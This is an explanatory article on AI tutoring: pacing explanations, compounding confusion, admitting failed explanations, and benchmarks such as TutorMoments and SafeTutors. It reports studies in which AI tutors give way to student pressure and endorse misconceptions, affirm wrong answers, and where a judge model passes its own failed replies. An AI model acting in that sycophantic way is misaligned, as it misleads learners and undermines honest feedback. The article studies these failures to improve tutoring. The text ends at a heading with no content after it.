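Many learners have already tried a problem and got it wrong by the time they write to the model. For example, someone might say that a positive test result must mean a 90% chance of illness. The model doesn't need to set them another problem to fail at. It can ask in one message how they got 90%, and then explain what their reasoning left out.

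### How much fine adjustment is worth

All this assumes that carefully adjusting to the learner helps. The most famous evidence is the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's 1984 claim that one-to-one tutoring raised students' results by two standard deviations, which would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of an ordinary class.

Part of that gain came from mastery learning, in which students stay on a topic until they have learned it. Chi and colleagues note that without this advantage Bloom's figure falls to about one standard deviation. VanLehn's 2011 review of experiments found a still smaller effect, and found that good computer tutors did nearly as well as human tutors.

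| Form of teaching | Advantage in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Human tutoring, Bloom (1984) | 2.0 |
| Human tutoring, VanLehn's review (2011) | 0.79 |
| Computer tutoring with feedback and hints on each step, VanLehn's review (2011) | 0.76 |

VanLehn compared tutoring with teaching the same content without a tutor, while Bloom compared it with ordinary classes. An advantage of about 0.75 standard deviations is still large, because it would move an average student ahead of roughly 77% of those without a tutor.

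The small gap between people and computers is the more surprising result. A human tutor can respond to a hesitation or a half-finished sentence, while these programs respond only when the student enters a step. If tutoring worked because of such fine adjustment, human tutors should have been much more effective. In the same review, programs that discussed each step in still smaller pieces had an average advantage of only 0.40. Those figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that smaller pieces do harm, but they don't support the idea that smaller is always better. Most of the benefit probably comes from having the student do the steps, with feedback on each one and a hint when they need it.

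Other experiments that VanLehn describes suggest that a rough idea of what the student knows is enough for much of the gain. Tutors taught better when researchers told them which correct ideas their students were missing, but detailed information about students' false beliefs typically did not improve their teaching. In another experiment, tutors who stayed with one student had more chance to get to know that student, but were no more effective than tutors who kept switching.

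A chat model should therefore get the basics right before trying anything subtler. It should divide the problem into sensible steps, let the learner do them, respond to each attempt and move on when the learner is ready. For the programs in VanLehn's review, designers had worked out the steps in advance, but a chat model has to find them for whatever someone asks.

Human tutors rarely adjust their explanations to a student's false beliefs, so they are a poor guide to how much more a model could gain by doing so. Reteaching the correct method seems to be enough for most students who make algebra errors. It may not be enough for someone who has seen the 9 in 98 worked out twice and still thinks that a test that catches 90% of cases must be right 90% of the time.

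## Confusion that builds up, and admitting that an explanation has failed

A person who has seen the answer worked out twice and still disagrees may have misread something near the beginning. Suppose the model told the learner whose mother tested positive that the test "gives a false alarm 9% of the time". The intended meaning was that the test flags 9% of healthy people, but the learner thought that 9% of positive results are wrong. That is a natural reading, and it fits their belief that the test is right 90% of the time.

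By an unlucky coincidence, the later numbers all fit this misreading too.

| What the model writes | What the learner takes it to mean |
|---|---|
| The test gives a false alarm 9% of the time | 9% of positive results are wrong |
| 98 people test positive, in groups of 9 and 89 | 9 of them are false alarms and 89 are ill |
| So the chance is 9 in 98 | The chance of a false alarm is 9 in 98 |

The learner writes "9 in 98, got it", and the model congratulates them. The learner then asks whether their mother should start treatment before the follow-up appointment. The model takes this as a sign that it hasn't said enough, and adds paragraphs on sensitivity and Bayes' rule. The learner asks why the clinic would bother with a second test when 89 of the 98 are ill. The model explains base rates, and the learner writes "ok".

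This is compounding confusion, which grows because each new step depends on an earlier one that the learner did not understand. Adding detail makes it worse, because the learner interprets the detail based on the original mistake. Asking "9% of whom?" at the start would have exposed the problem. By the end, the learner has several false beliefs to give up, even though the model's answer looks correct.

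Language models have trouble with correct answers that rest on bad reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, looked at such answers from real students on Eedi, a mathematics platform. A frontier language model detected the misconception in 84% of cases, and a smaller model trained for the task detected it in 57%. Of the failures, 71% came from two types of question, where faulty reasoning happens to produce the right number.

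### Where the trouble comes from

A learner can get lost because they lack knowledge that the explanation relied on, because the explanation was poor, or because the model made a mistake. If they don't know that a healthy person can test positive, the model has to tell them, and rewording the arithmetic won't help. "A false alarm 9% of the time" is a poor explanation because it has two meanings and the learner took the wrong one. The model would make a mistake if it read 9% of healthy people as 9 people, added these 9 false alarms to the 9 correct positive results, and announced a chance of 50%. A learner who had correctly worked out that there were 89 false alarms might then doubt their answer.

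All of these can produce the same puzzled message from the learner. It makes sense for the model to redo its own arithmetic first, because this takes the learner no time and a mistake there would spoil everything that follows. It can then reread its sentences for ambiguity. If it finds no error or ambiguity, it can ask the learner to say in their own words what the 9% refers to.

The model can't rely on learners to find its mistakes. In a study at the Stevens Institute of Technology, most participants struggled to spot a chatbot's factual errors even with reading materials and internet access, and the errors they missed harmed their learning. According to Stevens News, people who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors, while non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report them. Learners who are new to a subject most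 need an explanation, but they have little to check it against, so they have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

### When confusion helps

Not all confusion is a failure. *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes experiments in which the two psychologists and their colleagues confused learners on purpose. Each learner discussed the flaws in research studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. On some topics the characters disagreed, with one or both of them saying something false, and asked the learner who was right. The characters corrected all their false statements by the end of the conversation.

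When the disagreement confused learners, they gained substantially more than they did on topics without one, including on transfer tests with very different studies to criticize. Otherwise, they gained about the same amount. In a later experiment, some learners were told that some of their correct answers were wrong. Those who reported being confused by this learned more than learners who got accurate feedback.

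The researchers controlled which learners heard a disagreement, but not which of them were confused by it. Noticing that two claims conflict takes attention and some knowledge of the subject, and learners who have both might have gained more anyway. D'Mello and Graesser attribute the benefit to the thinking people do to resolve their confusion, not to the confusion itself.

Whether people resolve their confusion appears to matter a great deal. In another experiment, learners studied how devices such as doorbells and toasters work and then tried to diagnose a fault. Afterwards they watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been from moment to moment. Some learners' confusion rose to a peak and then fell, while others' kept rising slowly. Those who had partly resolved their confusion did better on a comprehension test. Lehman (2014) likewise argues in *Interventions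 to Regulate Confusion during Learning* that confusion is only an opportunity to learn, and that learners have to put in effort to use it and don't always succeed.

D'Mello and Graesser sketch a model in which learners miss small discrepancies, are confused by moderate ones, and are bewildered by very large ones. In the model, confusion that lasts too long turns into frustration, and lasting frustration turns into boredom, at which point the learner gives up. They saw these shifts in sessions with AutoTutor, a program that teaches through typed conversation. They have not measured how long each stage lasts, but expect it to depend on the person and the task.

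In the running example, a learner who says 90% and then realizes that only 10 people in 1,000 are ill is confused in a useful way, because they can say what doesn't fit and sort it out in a minute by counting the healthy people. The learner who writes "ok" after the paragraph on base rates can't say what confuses them and may not know that they are confused.

A chat model should produce useful confusion with true statements, such as the comparison with the hospital ward. The experimenters could use false ones because they knew every participant would stay for the correction. Even so, D'Mello and Graesser advise against deliberately confusing weak or unmotivated learners.

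### Practice without progress

Confusion can also last for many problems without anyone addressing it. In 2013 Joseph Beck and Yue Gong described students who keep practising a skill in a tutoring program without mastering it. They called this wheel-spinning, after a car stuck in mud, and used the term for students who hadn't mastered a skill after ten problems. It happened in 31% of student-skill pairs in one tutoring program and 38% in another. Such programs keep setting problems until the student masters the skill, even if the student has learned nothing from the first twenty.

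Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, analysed observations of Filipino students learning about scatterplots from such a program. Their analysis suggests that confusion, but not boredom, causes wheel-spinning. If so, encouraging students to try harder is unlikely to help. They also found signs that wheel-spinning leads students to game the program, meaning that they look for ways to get answers from it without thinking. Observations are weak evidence about causes, but it's plausible that someone who has failed ten times would start looking for a way round the problem.

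A chat model can also keep a learner practicing without improving, because it can invent new problems indefinitely. Giving more help after a failure and less after a success can hide the lack of progress. The learner fails, the model does most of the step, the learner finishes it correctly, the model withdraws its help, and the learner fails again. Because half of the answers are right, the learner appears to be improving.

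The model can act before a learner has failed ten times. Later research on one of the same programs found that the first three problems were enough to distinguish students who would wheel-spin from those who would persist and succeed. Useful clues included whether their answers were right, how often they asked for hints and how long they took. If a learner makes the same mistake on two or three versions of the screening problem, the model should change the explanation instead of the numbers in the problem.

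### Signs in the learner's messages

Confused learners rarely tell a tutor that they are confused. D'Mello and Graesser found the words "I'm confused" once in 1,167 responses from 28 learners using AutoTutor, although videos showed that confusion was common. Such statements were similarly rare in transcripts of sessions with human tutors. Learners in the experiments with disagreeing characters were also reluctant to admit confusion, even when their answers to the next question clearly showed it.

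LearnLab's *Student uncertainty* lists pauses, loudness and intonation as cues to uncertainty. Typing hides these, but some signs of confusion still appear in writing. When students using AutoTutor were confused, they tended to give slow, short, poor answers with few linking words such as "because", and to use stock phrases like "please repeat" instead of saying anything about the subject. Confusion was also more common after vague hints and negative feedback.

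In a conversation about the screening test, the signs might look like this:

- The learner asks a question that the model has already answered, such as how many people were ill.
- Their replies shrink from two sentences to "ok".
- They use a term wrongly, for example by asking what their mother's false-positive rate is.
- They agree without adding anything, and don't use the new idea in their next message.
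- They ask something that doesn't follow from the explanation, such as which treatment the 89 people will get.

None of these proves much alone. Someone who writes "ok" may be satisfied or just busy. An expert may write short replies from the beginning, so a change in how the person writes is more informative than the length of one message. The question about treating the 89 is the most useful item on the list because it reveals what the learner believes. The model should ask itself what would have to be true for the question to make sense, which in this case is that the 89 are ill.

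### Models that get lost

The model, rather than the person, may be building on an early mistake. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from standard tests into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. Another language model played a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

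In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours to have 60. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too soon will give three hours, and may then try to adjust that answer instead of starting again.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when models got an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they got it all at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message brought scores back to about 95% of the original, so splitting the instruction was not the main cause of the drop. Models could still do well in conversation, where their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

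Laban and colleagues found that models answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in the middle. Models that reason at length before replying, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the others.

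The simulated users were never confused and always eventually gave the model everything it needed, so the experiment doesn't show how models handle a struggling learner. But a tutor also gets information about a learner in pieces. If a model decides from the first message that someone has just forgotten a formula, it could hold on to that diagnosis as it does to "three hours".

The models in this experiment are from 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse when information comes in pieces. They trained several small models to match, in conversation, what the same models did when given everything at once, and this recovered 92% to 100% of the performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user intends,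 rather than lacking ability.

Restating what has been said is a simple but partial remedy. When Laban and colleagues had the user restate everything at the end, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it received the full instruction in one message. A tutor that suspects it has lost track of the conversation could make a similar summary itself, including only what the learner has actually said and not what it assumed. In the running example, the summary would show that the learner had never said who the 89 people were.

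### Tutors that confirm a wrong answer

A model may also have the right explanation and abandon it when the learner objects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with scripted students who stated a misconception and, after a reply, pressed the tutor to agree. The misconceptions came from six school and university subjects. Some students appealed to an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), some asked the tutor not to tell them they were wrong, and some defended their mistake with advanced jargon that didn't apply.

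| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misplaced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Overall, the tutors endorsed or blurred the misconception in 14.1% of replies, but the real figure may be higher. Two language models judged the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the cases where the models disagreed. The researchers also checked 98 replies on which the models agreed and found that 10 had wrongly passed. If that proportion holds for the rest, the tutors endorsed or blurred the misconception in more than 20% of replies. GPT-5.2, which was both a tutor and a judge, passed all of its own failed replies.

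The students were invented and the pressure was deliberate, so the figures don't measure how often tutors mislead real students. Preference training, which can reward agreement, is one likely cause. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor may reasonably soften a correction or follow a teacher's notation, and they counted a reply as a failure only if it left the misconception uncorrected.

Tutors can also confirm wrong answers without being pressured. The University of Wollongong tested a chatbot called SmartTest with law students. On questions about legal scenarios, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback. On simpler short-answer questions, the share was 6% to 27%. Sometimes the chatbot affirmed an incorrect answer and then gave the correct one, which could leave a student thinking both were acceptable.

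The person with the worried mother might push back by citing a leaflet that describes the test as "90% accurate". A model that replies "you're right, I apologize" has given up the correct answer. It would do better to explain that the leaflet's 90% is probably the share of ill people who test positive.

### Admitting failure and starting again

When an explanation has failed, the model should say so, because otherwise the learner may take the next message as a continuation and try to fit it to what they already believe. For the misreading at the start of this section, the model could write:

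> I don't think my explanation is working, and one of my sentences was misleading. I wrote that the test gives a false alarm "9% of the time", but I should have said that it flags 9% of healthy people. The total of 98 positive results is still right. Let's go back to the 1,000 people, 10 of whom are ill. If the clinic called everyone who tested positive into one room, how many of them could be ill, at most?

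The answer is 10, because only 10 people are ill to begin with. The learner can see at once, from a number they never disputed, that 89 of the people in the room can't be ill.

The message returns to the last point that is clearly common ground, the 10 ill people. Going back only one step, to the 9 in 98, would not have been enough, because the learner had taken those words to mean the opposite. The message also says what is still correct, so that the learner doesn't discard the 98 too. It replaces percentages with people in a room because a learner who has misread "9%" may misread it again.

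The model should take responsibility only for what it did. If it had given the chance as 50%, it should call that a mistake, give the right figure and tell the learner that their 89 was correct. If the learner hadn't known that healthy people can test positive, nobody has done anything wrong, and the model can say that there is a fact about tests they haven't covered yet. Apologizing for a correct statement would mislead the learner by suggesting it was false.

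An apology is empty if a model writes "Sorry for the confusion!" and then repeats the same explanation in slightly different words. *Honest Non-Signals*, a 2026 essay, argues that when a person backs down after a challenge, we can infer that they have reconsidered, but when an AI does, it mostly reflects a common pattern in its training data. If that is right, an AI's apology is useful only to the extent that the AI also corrects the explanation.

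A model that writes "As I explained above" blames the learner, which is unfair when the earlier sentence was ambiguous. False reassurance is harder to recognize because it sounds kind. Telling someone who thinks 89 of the 98 are ill that "you've basically got it" gives them a reason to stop asking. The model can be both kind and accurate by saying that they have the right two groups but have swapped which one is ill.

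After the restart, the learner has to use the new explanation. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared ways of responding to students' mistakes. A tutor that stepped in after each error and asked questions until the student reached the correct answer improved learning. Students found this less frustrating, even though they spent nearly twice as long practising. The improvement was on the skills they had practised, so it may not extend to new kinds of problem. Having a language model explain each student's particular error did not detectably improve learning, and explanations were not reliably better than just showing the correct answer.

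If a second restart also fails, a third is probably not worth the learner's time. The model can instead suggest a diagram, a video or a person to ask, such as someone at the clinic that sent the letter, where staff explain such results every week. It should also make sure the learner takes away the practical point, that their mother is probably healthy and should keep the appointment.

### Whether admitting failure costs confidence

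One objection is that learners will stop trusting a tutor that admits to failing, and then stop listening to it. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In four experiments, people generalized more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. For example, a student might excuse a teacher's mistake as the result of a bad morning, but conclude from one chatbot's mistake that chatbots can't do statistics.

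Those experiments concern the error itself, but a tutor that has already made one must decide whether to admit it. The evidence favours admitting it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it err, but trusted and relied on it more if they learned why it made errors. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat assistant. They trusted the assistant more if it told them about its mistakes than if it made no attempt to repair trust, and telling them early tended to work better.

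Who makes the correction also seems to matter. PulseAugur's *Social chatbots should self-correct errors to maintain user trust, study finds* summarizes research in which chatbots that corrected themselves kept more credibility than those corrected by an outside source. The learner's mother may well hear the right figure from a doctor on the day of the appointment, so a model that doesn't correct its own mistake risks losing more credibility.

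The Stevens study found that the errors people missed harmed their learning, which is a reason for a tutor to admit mistakes even if most learners would never notice them and silence might keep their trust. Trust is useful to a learner only if it rises and falls with the tutor's reliability, so some loss of confidence after a real mistake is a good result. Dzindolet's finding is a concern for the same reason, because an explanation that makes people rely more on an unreliable aid doesn't help them.

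Expressing doubt about everything doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, a chatbot that did this made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. Admitting a specific error, as in "I was wrong about the 50%," shows the learner which number to replace, whereas "I may be wrong about any of this" gives them nothing to check.

The studies of admission measured trust rather than understanding, and they dealt with mistakes, whereas many failed explanations contain none. Telling someone that an explanation was unclear probably reduces their trust in the explainer less than telling them it was false. It may also protect their self-confidence, because someone who has been lost for six messages can easily decide that they are bad at maths. If the trouble actually began with an ambiguous sentence, it helps them to know that.

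## How tutoring behaviour is tested, and how current models do

Developers can only improve how a model paces its explanations if they can measure it. Suppose the learner whose mother tested positive has just worked out the 89 false alarms, and the model replies, "Great! So 9 + 89 = 98, and 9/98 is about 9%." A test that checks only the arithmetic would pass this correct, friendly reply, even though the model did two steps that the learner could probably have done.

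Researchers mostly score such replies in one of three ways. Teachers can rate the reply against a rubric, a fixed list of points such as whether it gives away the answer. This is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model as the judge instead, with the same rubric. Neither method shows what would have happened next in the lesson. In a replay, researchers stop a real lesson at a chosen point and let the model take over as tutor, with another model playing the student. Someone still has to score the result, so errors can come from the judge as well as the simulated student.

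### Scoring one reply at a time

In 2025 Kaushal Maurya and colleagues combined earlier rubrics into one taxonomy. It covers, among other things, whether the tutor finds the student's mistake, reveals the answer, and leaves the student with something to do. The reply above would lose marks on the last two. In a shared task at the BEA workshop that year, research teams competed to build programs that rate tutors' replies. Adak and colleagues conclude that automatic ratings are still imperfect, and that model judges don't match people's ratings on every part of the taxonomy.

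*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,490 prompts from human experts for three common tutoring tasks. The prompts are at the level of US high schools and of Advanced Placement courses, which prepare pupils for university.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure open-ended teaching ability in mathematics. It tests both how well a model understands the student's work and how well it teaches. It scores the teaching with a reward model that its developers trained to rate replies that scaffold higher than replies that give the answer away.

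The newest results come from Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.80 out of 1 across three measures of understanding the student and four of teaching. The researchers also cut off human teachers' lessons partway through and had models write the next reply. In lessons from MathDial, where a language model plays the student, a reward model scored Gemini's reply higher than the teacher's 75% of the time. It scored replies from Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, higher than the teacher's 82% of the time.

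These win rates are high, but a reward model that always scores scaffolding higher will do so even when the student no longer needs it. When the same researchers had the models teach for several turns, with a prompt that gave no guidance on when to help, Qwen3.8-27B was the weakest tutor they tested. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* also notes that benchmarks define scaffolding differently, so a good score on one may be a poor guide to performance on another.

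### Replaying real lessons

Whether a hint is a good idea depends on when the tutor gives it. The non-profit research institute Ai2 released *TutorMoments*, a test of that timing, in August 2026. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, describes how the test works.

The researchers started with 462 transcripts of online one-to-one lessons, nearly all in mathematics, with US pupils in grades 2 to 7. The average lesson lasted 54 minutes and had 384 turns. A group of 27 experienced teachers annotated 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 moments when the tutor tried, or should have tried, to make the work easier or more demanding. The teachers described each situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked. An average of 3.5 teachers looked at each moment, and the majority decided what it called for. They chose scaffolding in 738 cases and a push for rigour in 260. A push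 for rigour means getting the student to think harder, for instance by explaining a correct answer or trying a harder problem alone.

In the running example, a learner who says that healthy people can't test positive needs scaffolding. A learner who has just worked out, without help, that the chance is 34% when 50 people are ill is ready for a push. The tutor could ask them why the chance went up even though the test stayed the same.

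For the replays, the researchers used 260 moments of each kind. The model being tested read the lesson up to that moment and then wrote three turns, with Claude Opus 4.6 replying as the student after each of the first two. So that it would keep the real pupil's misconceptions, the researchers gave it a description of the pupil and the whole original lesson. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the tutor. It described what the tutor had done, split the description into short statements, and used them to decide whether the tutor had scaffolded, pushed or over-helped.

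A tutor got credit for scaffolding when the student needed it, or for pushing when the student was ready, but only if it didn't also over-help. A third score was the share of all moments at which it avoided over-helping. Each model was tested with a plain prompt, which told it to use what it knew about great tutoring, and a trade-off prompt, which explained the trade-off between scaffolding, over-helping and pushing. In the table, the number for the plain prompt comes first.

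| Tutor | Scaffolds when needed | Pushes when ready | Avoids over-help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 → 0.858 | 0.208 → 0.831 | 0.462 → 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 → 0.831 | 0.085 → 0.792 | 0.437 → 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 → 0.896 | 0.223 → 0.712 | 0.546 → 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 → 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.646 | 0.598 → 0.817 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.269 → 0.773 | 0.046 → 0.531 | 0.173 → 0.665 |
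| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 → 0.712 | 0.088 → 0.492 | 0.379 → 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.181 → 0.738 | 0.023 → 0.404 | 0.188 → 0.598 |
| Human tutors | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.496 |

With the plain prompt, every model pushed properly at fewer than a quarter of the moments that called for it. GPT-5.5 did so at fewer than 5% of them, and it over-helped at 83% of all moments.

The human tutors' scores also look poor, but they don't show the best that human tutors can do, or even how they typically do. Ai2 points out that the teachers were looking for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the set is full of missed opportunities. The tutors were trained volunteers and college students on a work-study programme, and nobody had given them the trade-off prompt. They also had less room, since the average turn in the transcripts is under ten words, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 85 tokens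 a turn when Macina and colleagues repeated the test. A longer turn has room for both a hint and a harder question, but also for more over-help.

### A missing skill or a missing default

A few sentences in its prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on pushing for rigour from 0.085 to 0.792, so it must already have been able to push students. This suggests that models' shortcomings as tutors are mostly in their default behaviour rather than their ability.

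A rerun by Macina and colleagues at ETH Zurich supports this. They used 100 of the moments, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the student and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8's rigour score rose from 0.48 with the plain prompt to 0.92, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 0.31 to 0.83. Opus's plain-prompt score was more than twice the 0.208 it got in Ai2's test, and the smaller sample can't account for so large a difference. The scores evidently depend a lot on the student and the judge, but the large rise appears in both tests.

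The trade-off prompt also reveals what the judge will look for, so a tutor could score well at both kinds of moment without telling them apart, by giving a small hint and then asking "why?" in every replay. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The trade-off prompt raised this figure from about 0.14 to 0.33 for Sonnet 4.6, so Sonnet adapted more to the situation. Opus 4.8 pushed more under the prompt, and its rigour score quadrupled, but it was not much better at choosing when to push. Its figure stayed at about 0.18, close to that of the human tutors.

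The models also seem to lack some skill. Given the same trade-off prompt, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.404 on rigour and Opus 0.831. The models pushed students in a narrow range of ways. Most of them asked students to justify their answers 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as human tutors did, while the human tutors were much more likely to step back and let the student work alone. A medical student preparing for an exam needs some practice doing whole problems without help, which being asked "how do you know?" after every answer doesn't provide.

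A model's default behaviour matters more than what it could do with a better prompt when someone opens an ordinary chat and asks about a test result. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) studied students on an introductory AI course who used a model with no teaching instructions, and found that the model rarely gave low levels of help. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies that make popular chat products knows whether those products switch to tutoring instructions when a user asks to be taught.

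### Telling a different method from a mistake

A tutor has to judge the learner's work before choosing between helping and pushing. Suppose the learner says, "For every ill person who tests positive there are about ten healthy ones, so it's one in eleven." This is right, but it takes a different route from the model's, and a tutor that rejects it discourages good thinking.

Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested this on logic proofs, where a program can list every valid next step. They used 516 half-finished proofs from a university tutoring system. Seven models first acted as students, each proposing a next step for every proof, and then as tutors, giving feedback on such steps. The tutors had to label each step as the best one, valid but less direct, or wrong.

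The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are right. The models scored 94% to 99% on the best steps, but 0% to 76% on valid alternatives and 4% to 55% on wrong steps, with different models erring in different directions.

| Model | Valid alternatives it called wrong | Wrong steps it called valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
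| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Llama's figures come from few cases. Showing the tutor the full correct solution made almost no difference. Adding a second tutor to check the first one's feedback didn't reliably help either, because the second tutor often repeated the first one's mistakes. When two annotators rated a sample of the feedback, it scored lowest on pinpointing the error and on giving the student something to act on. Much of it praised the student for a wrong step.

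These models are now old. The number of cases also implies that each model marked only its own proposals, and a model that has just made a mistake is probably more likely to accept it. So the study may exaggerate how often current models would approve a real student's error. Self-marking is a less likely explanation for the weakness with valid alternatives, since some models rejected their own correct reasoning.

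According to *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), instructors giving feedback on university coursework pointed out conceptual errors in 15.0% of their comments, compared with 4.8% to 7.4% for language models. The models mostly listed what was missing from the work. More than 80% of their comments were positive in tone, with little variation between strong and weak students, so a student can't learn much from the praise.

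### Longer conversations

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tutors remain safe over several turns. It contains 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, designed to elicit 11 kinds of harm to learning. In one example, a student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2. A harmful tutor tells the student that *x* is 5 and shows the working, while a safe one asks the student to put 2 into the equation and check. Three language models voted on whether each reply was harmful.

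Harm was common in all 11 models tested. On average it was 6 to 11 percentage points more common in conversations than in single replies, depending on the subject. The rise was much larger, from 17.7% to 77.8%, in one of the 11 categories, which covers too much trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it. GPT-5-mini, the only commercial model, reached about 90% in that category.

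The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the conversations used different questions from the single-turn test and the student's messages pushed the tutor further towards the harm with each turn. In the category for false or misleading information, harm actually fell, from 60.5% to 11.9%. Most of the models were also small or old.

Counting a worked solution as harm is a more basic problem, because a worked solution is sometimes the right reply to a patient or a beginner. SafeTutors may be a reasonable test for a tutor in a maths course, but a general chat model that passed every item would probably annoy many of its users. TutorMoments better avoids this problem because its teachers first decided what the student needed.

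### How well judges agree with teachers

If teachers don't agree on what good tutoring is, a model can't be expected to match them. Zhang and colleagues checked whether teachers agreed about both kinds of moment, and also compared their judge's decisions with what the teachers had written about the human tutors. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) made a similar comparison, for which three doctoral students with tutoring experience labelled 204 turns from lessons on Eedi. It reports their agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

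| | Scaffolding | Pushing for rigour |
|---|---|---|
| TutorMoments: moments on which all the teachers agreed | 68% | 63% |
| TutorMoments: Claude Opus 4.8 compared with the teachers (F1) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Eedi: agreement among the three annotators (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Eedi: GPT-5.4 compared with the annotators (F1) | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In both cases, the judge is good at recognizing scaffolding but much worse at recognizing pushes for rigour. In TutorMoments, Opus 4.8 found only 55% of the pushes that teachers noted, and 76% of the pushes it reported were ones teachers had noted. At those rates, it would report about 73 pushes for every 100 that teachers see, so the rigour scores are probably somewhat too low for everyone. Some of its apparent mistakes may actually be correct, since teachers tended to write about what was notable while the model described the lesson turn by turn.

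If the judge undercounts, that can't easily explain the whole rise from 0.208 to 0.831, because the same judge scored both prompts. It might explain part of the rise, though, because the trade-off prompt makes models ask for explanations, which may be the easiest kind of push for a judge to spot.

Over-help is also hard to judge. Opus 4.8 caught 82% of the cases that at least two teachers had flagged, but only 36% of the cases it reported were flagged by two teachers, and 72% by at least one. A tutor could therefore lose credit for help that most teachers wouldn't have flagged.

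Judges may also favour replies from their own family of models, and Opus 4.8 was both a tutor and the judge in Ai2's test. Opus still had the best rigour score under both prompts when the ETH rerun used a Gemini judge, so this bias is unlikely to be the main reason for its lead.

### How simulated students differ from real ones

A simulated learner who is lost tends to say "Oh, I see!" and get the next step right, whereas a real one may write "ok" and stop thinking. In pilot runs, Zhang and colleagues found that their simulated students learned unnaturally well, even though they could read what the real pupils had said. This is why the replays are short and the scores cover only the tutor's behaviour.

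*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares messages written by models with those written by real pupils. Using about 2,000 conversations between tutors and middle-school pupils on Eedi, the researchers had models write the pupil's next message and compared it with the original. When the pupil had made a mistake, models prompted to act like a student made the same mistake in 1% to 3% of cases, while small models trained on real pupils' messages did so in 5% to 8%. The trained models also did the same kind of thing as the pupil, such as answering a maths question, about two-thirds of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for the prompted models.

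Expecting a simulated student to make the exact same mistake is a harsh test, since a real pupil might make a different one on another day. But a simulated student that rarely shows a particular wrong belief is not much use for testing whether a tutor can deal with it. A model playing our learner would have to keep answering as if healthy people can't test positive until the tutor addressed that belief.

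In a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues, as reported by Adak and colleagues, teachers criticized simulated students for how attentive they were, how they wrote, how they expressed emotion and how inconsistent they were. Most of these faults make the tutor look better than it is. An attentive simulated student reads every word of a long explanation, so testers don't find out that a real person would have stopped halfway.

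Testing the simulated student after the lesson doesn't reliably show which tutor taught better. Macina and colleagues had the student, a small language model, try a new problem after each conversation with the tutor's messages hidden, and scored its improvement as a share of the most it could have gained. The improvement was 0.21 after lessons from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave away the solution in 5% of conversations, and still 0.14 after lessons from Qwen2.5-7B, which gave it away in 93%. The researchers call this measure a weak instrument for ranking tutors and attribute much of the gain to the student's own attempts at the problem.

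### From good behaviour to learning

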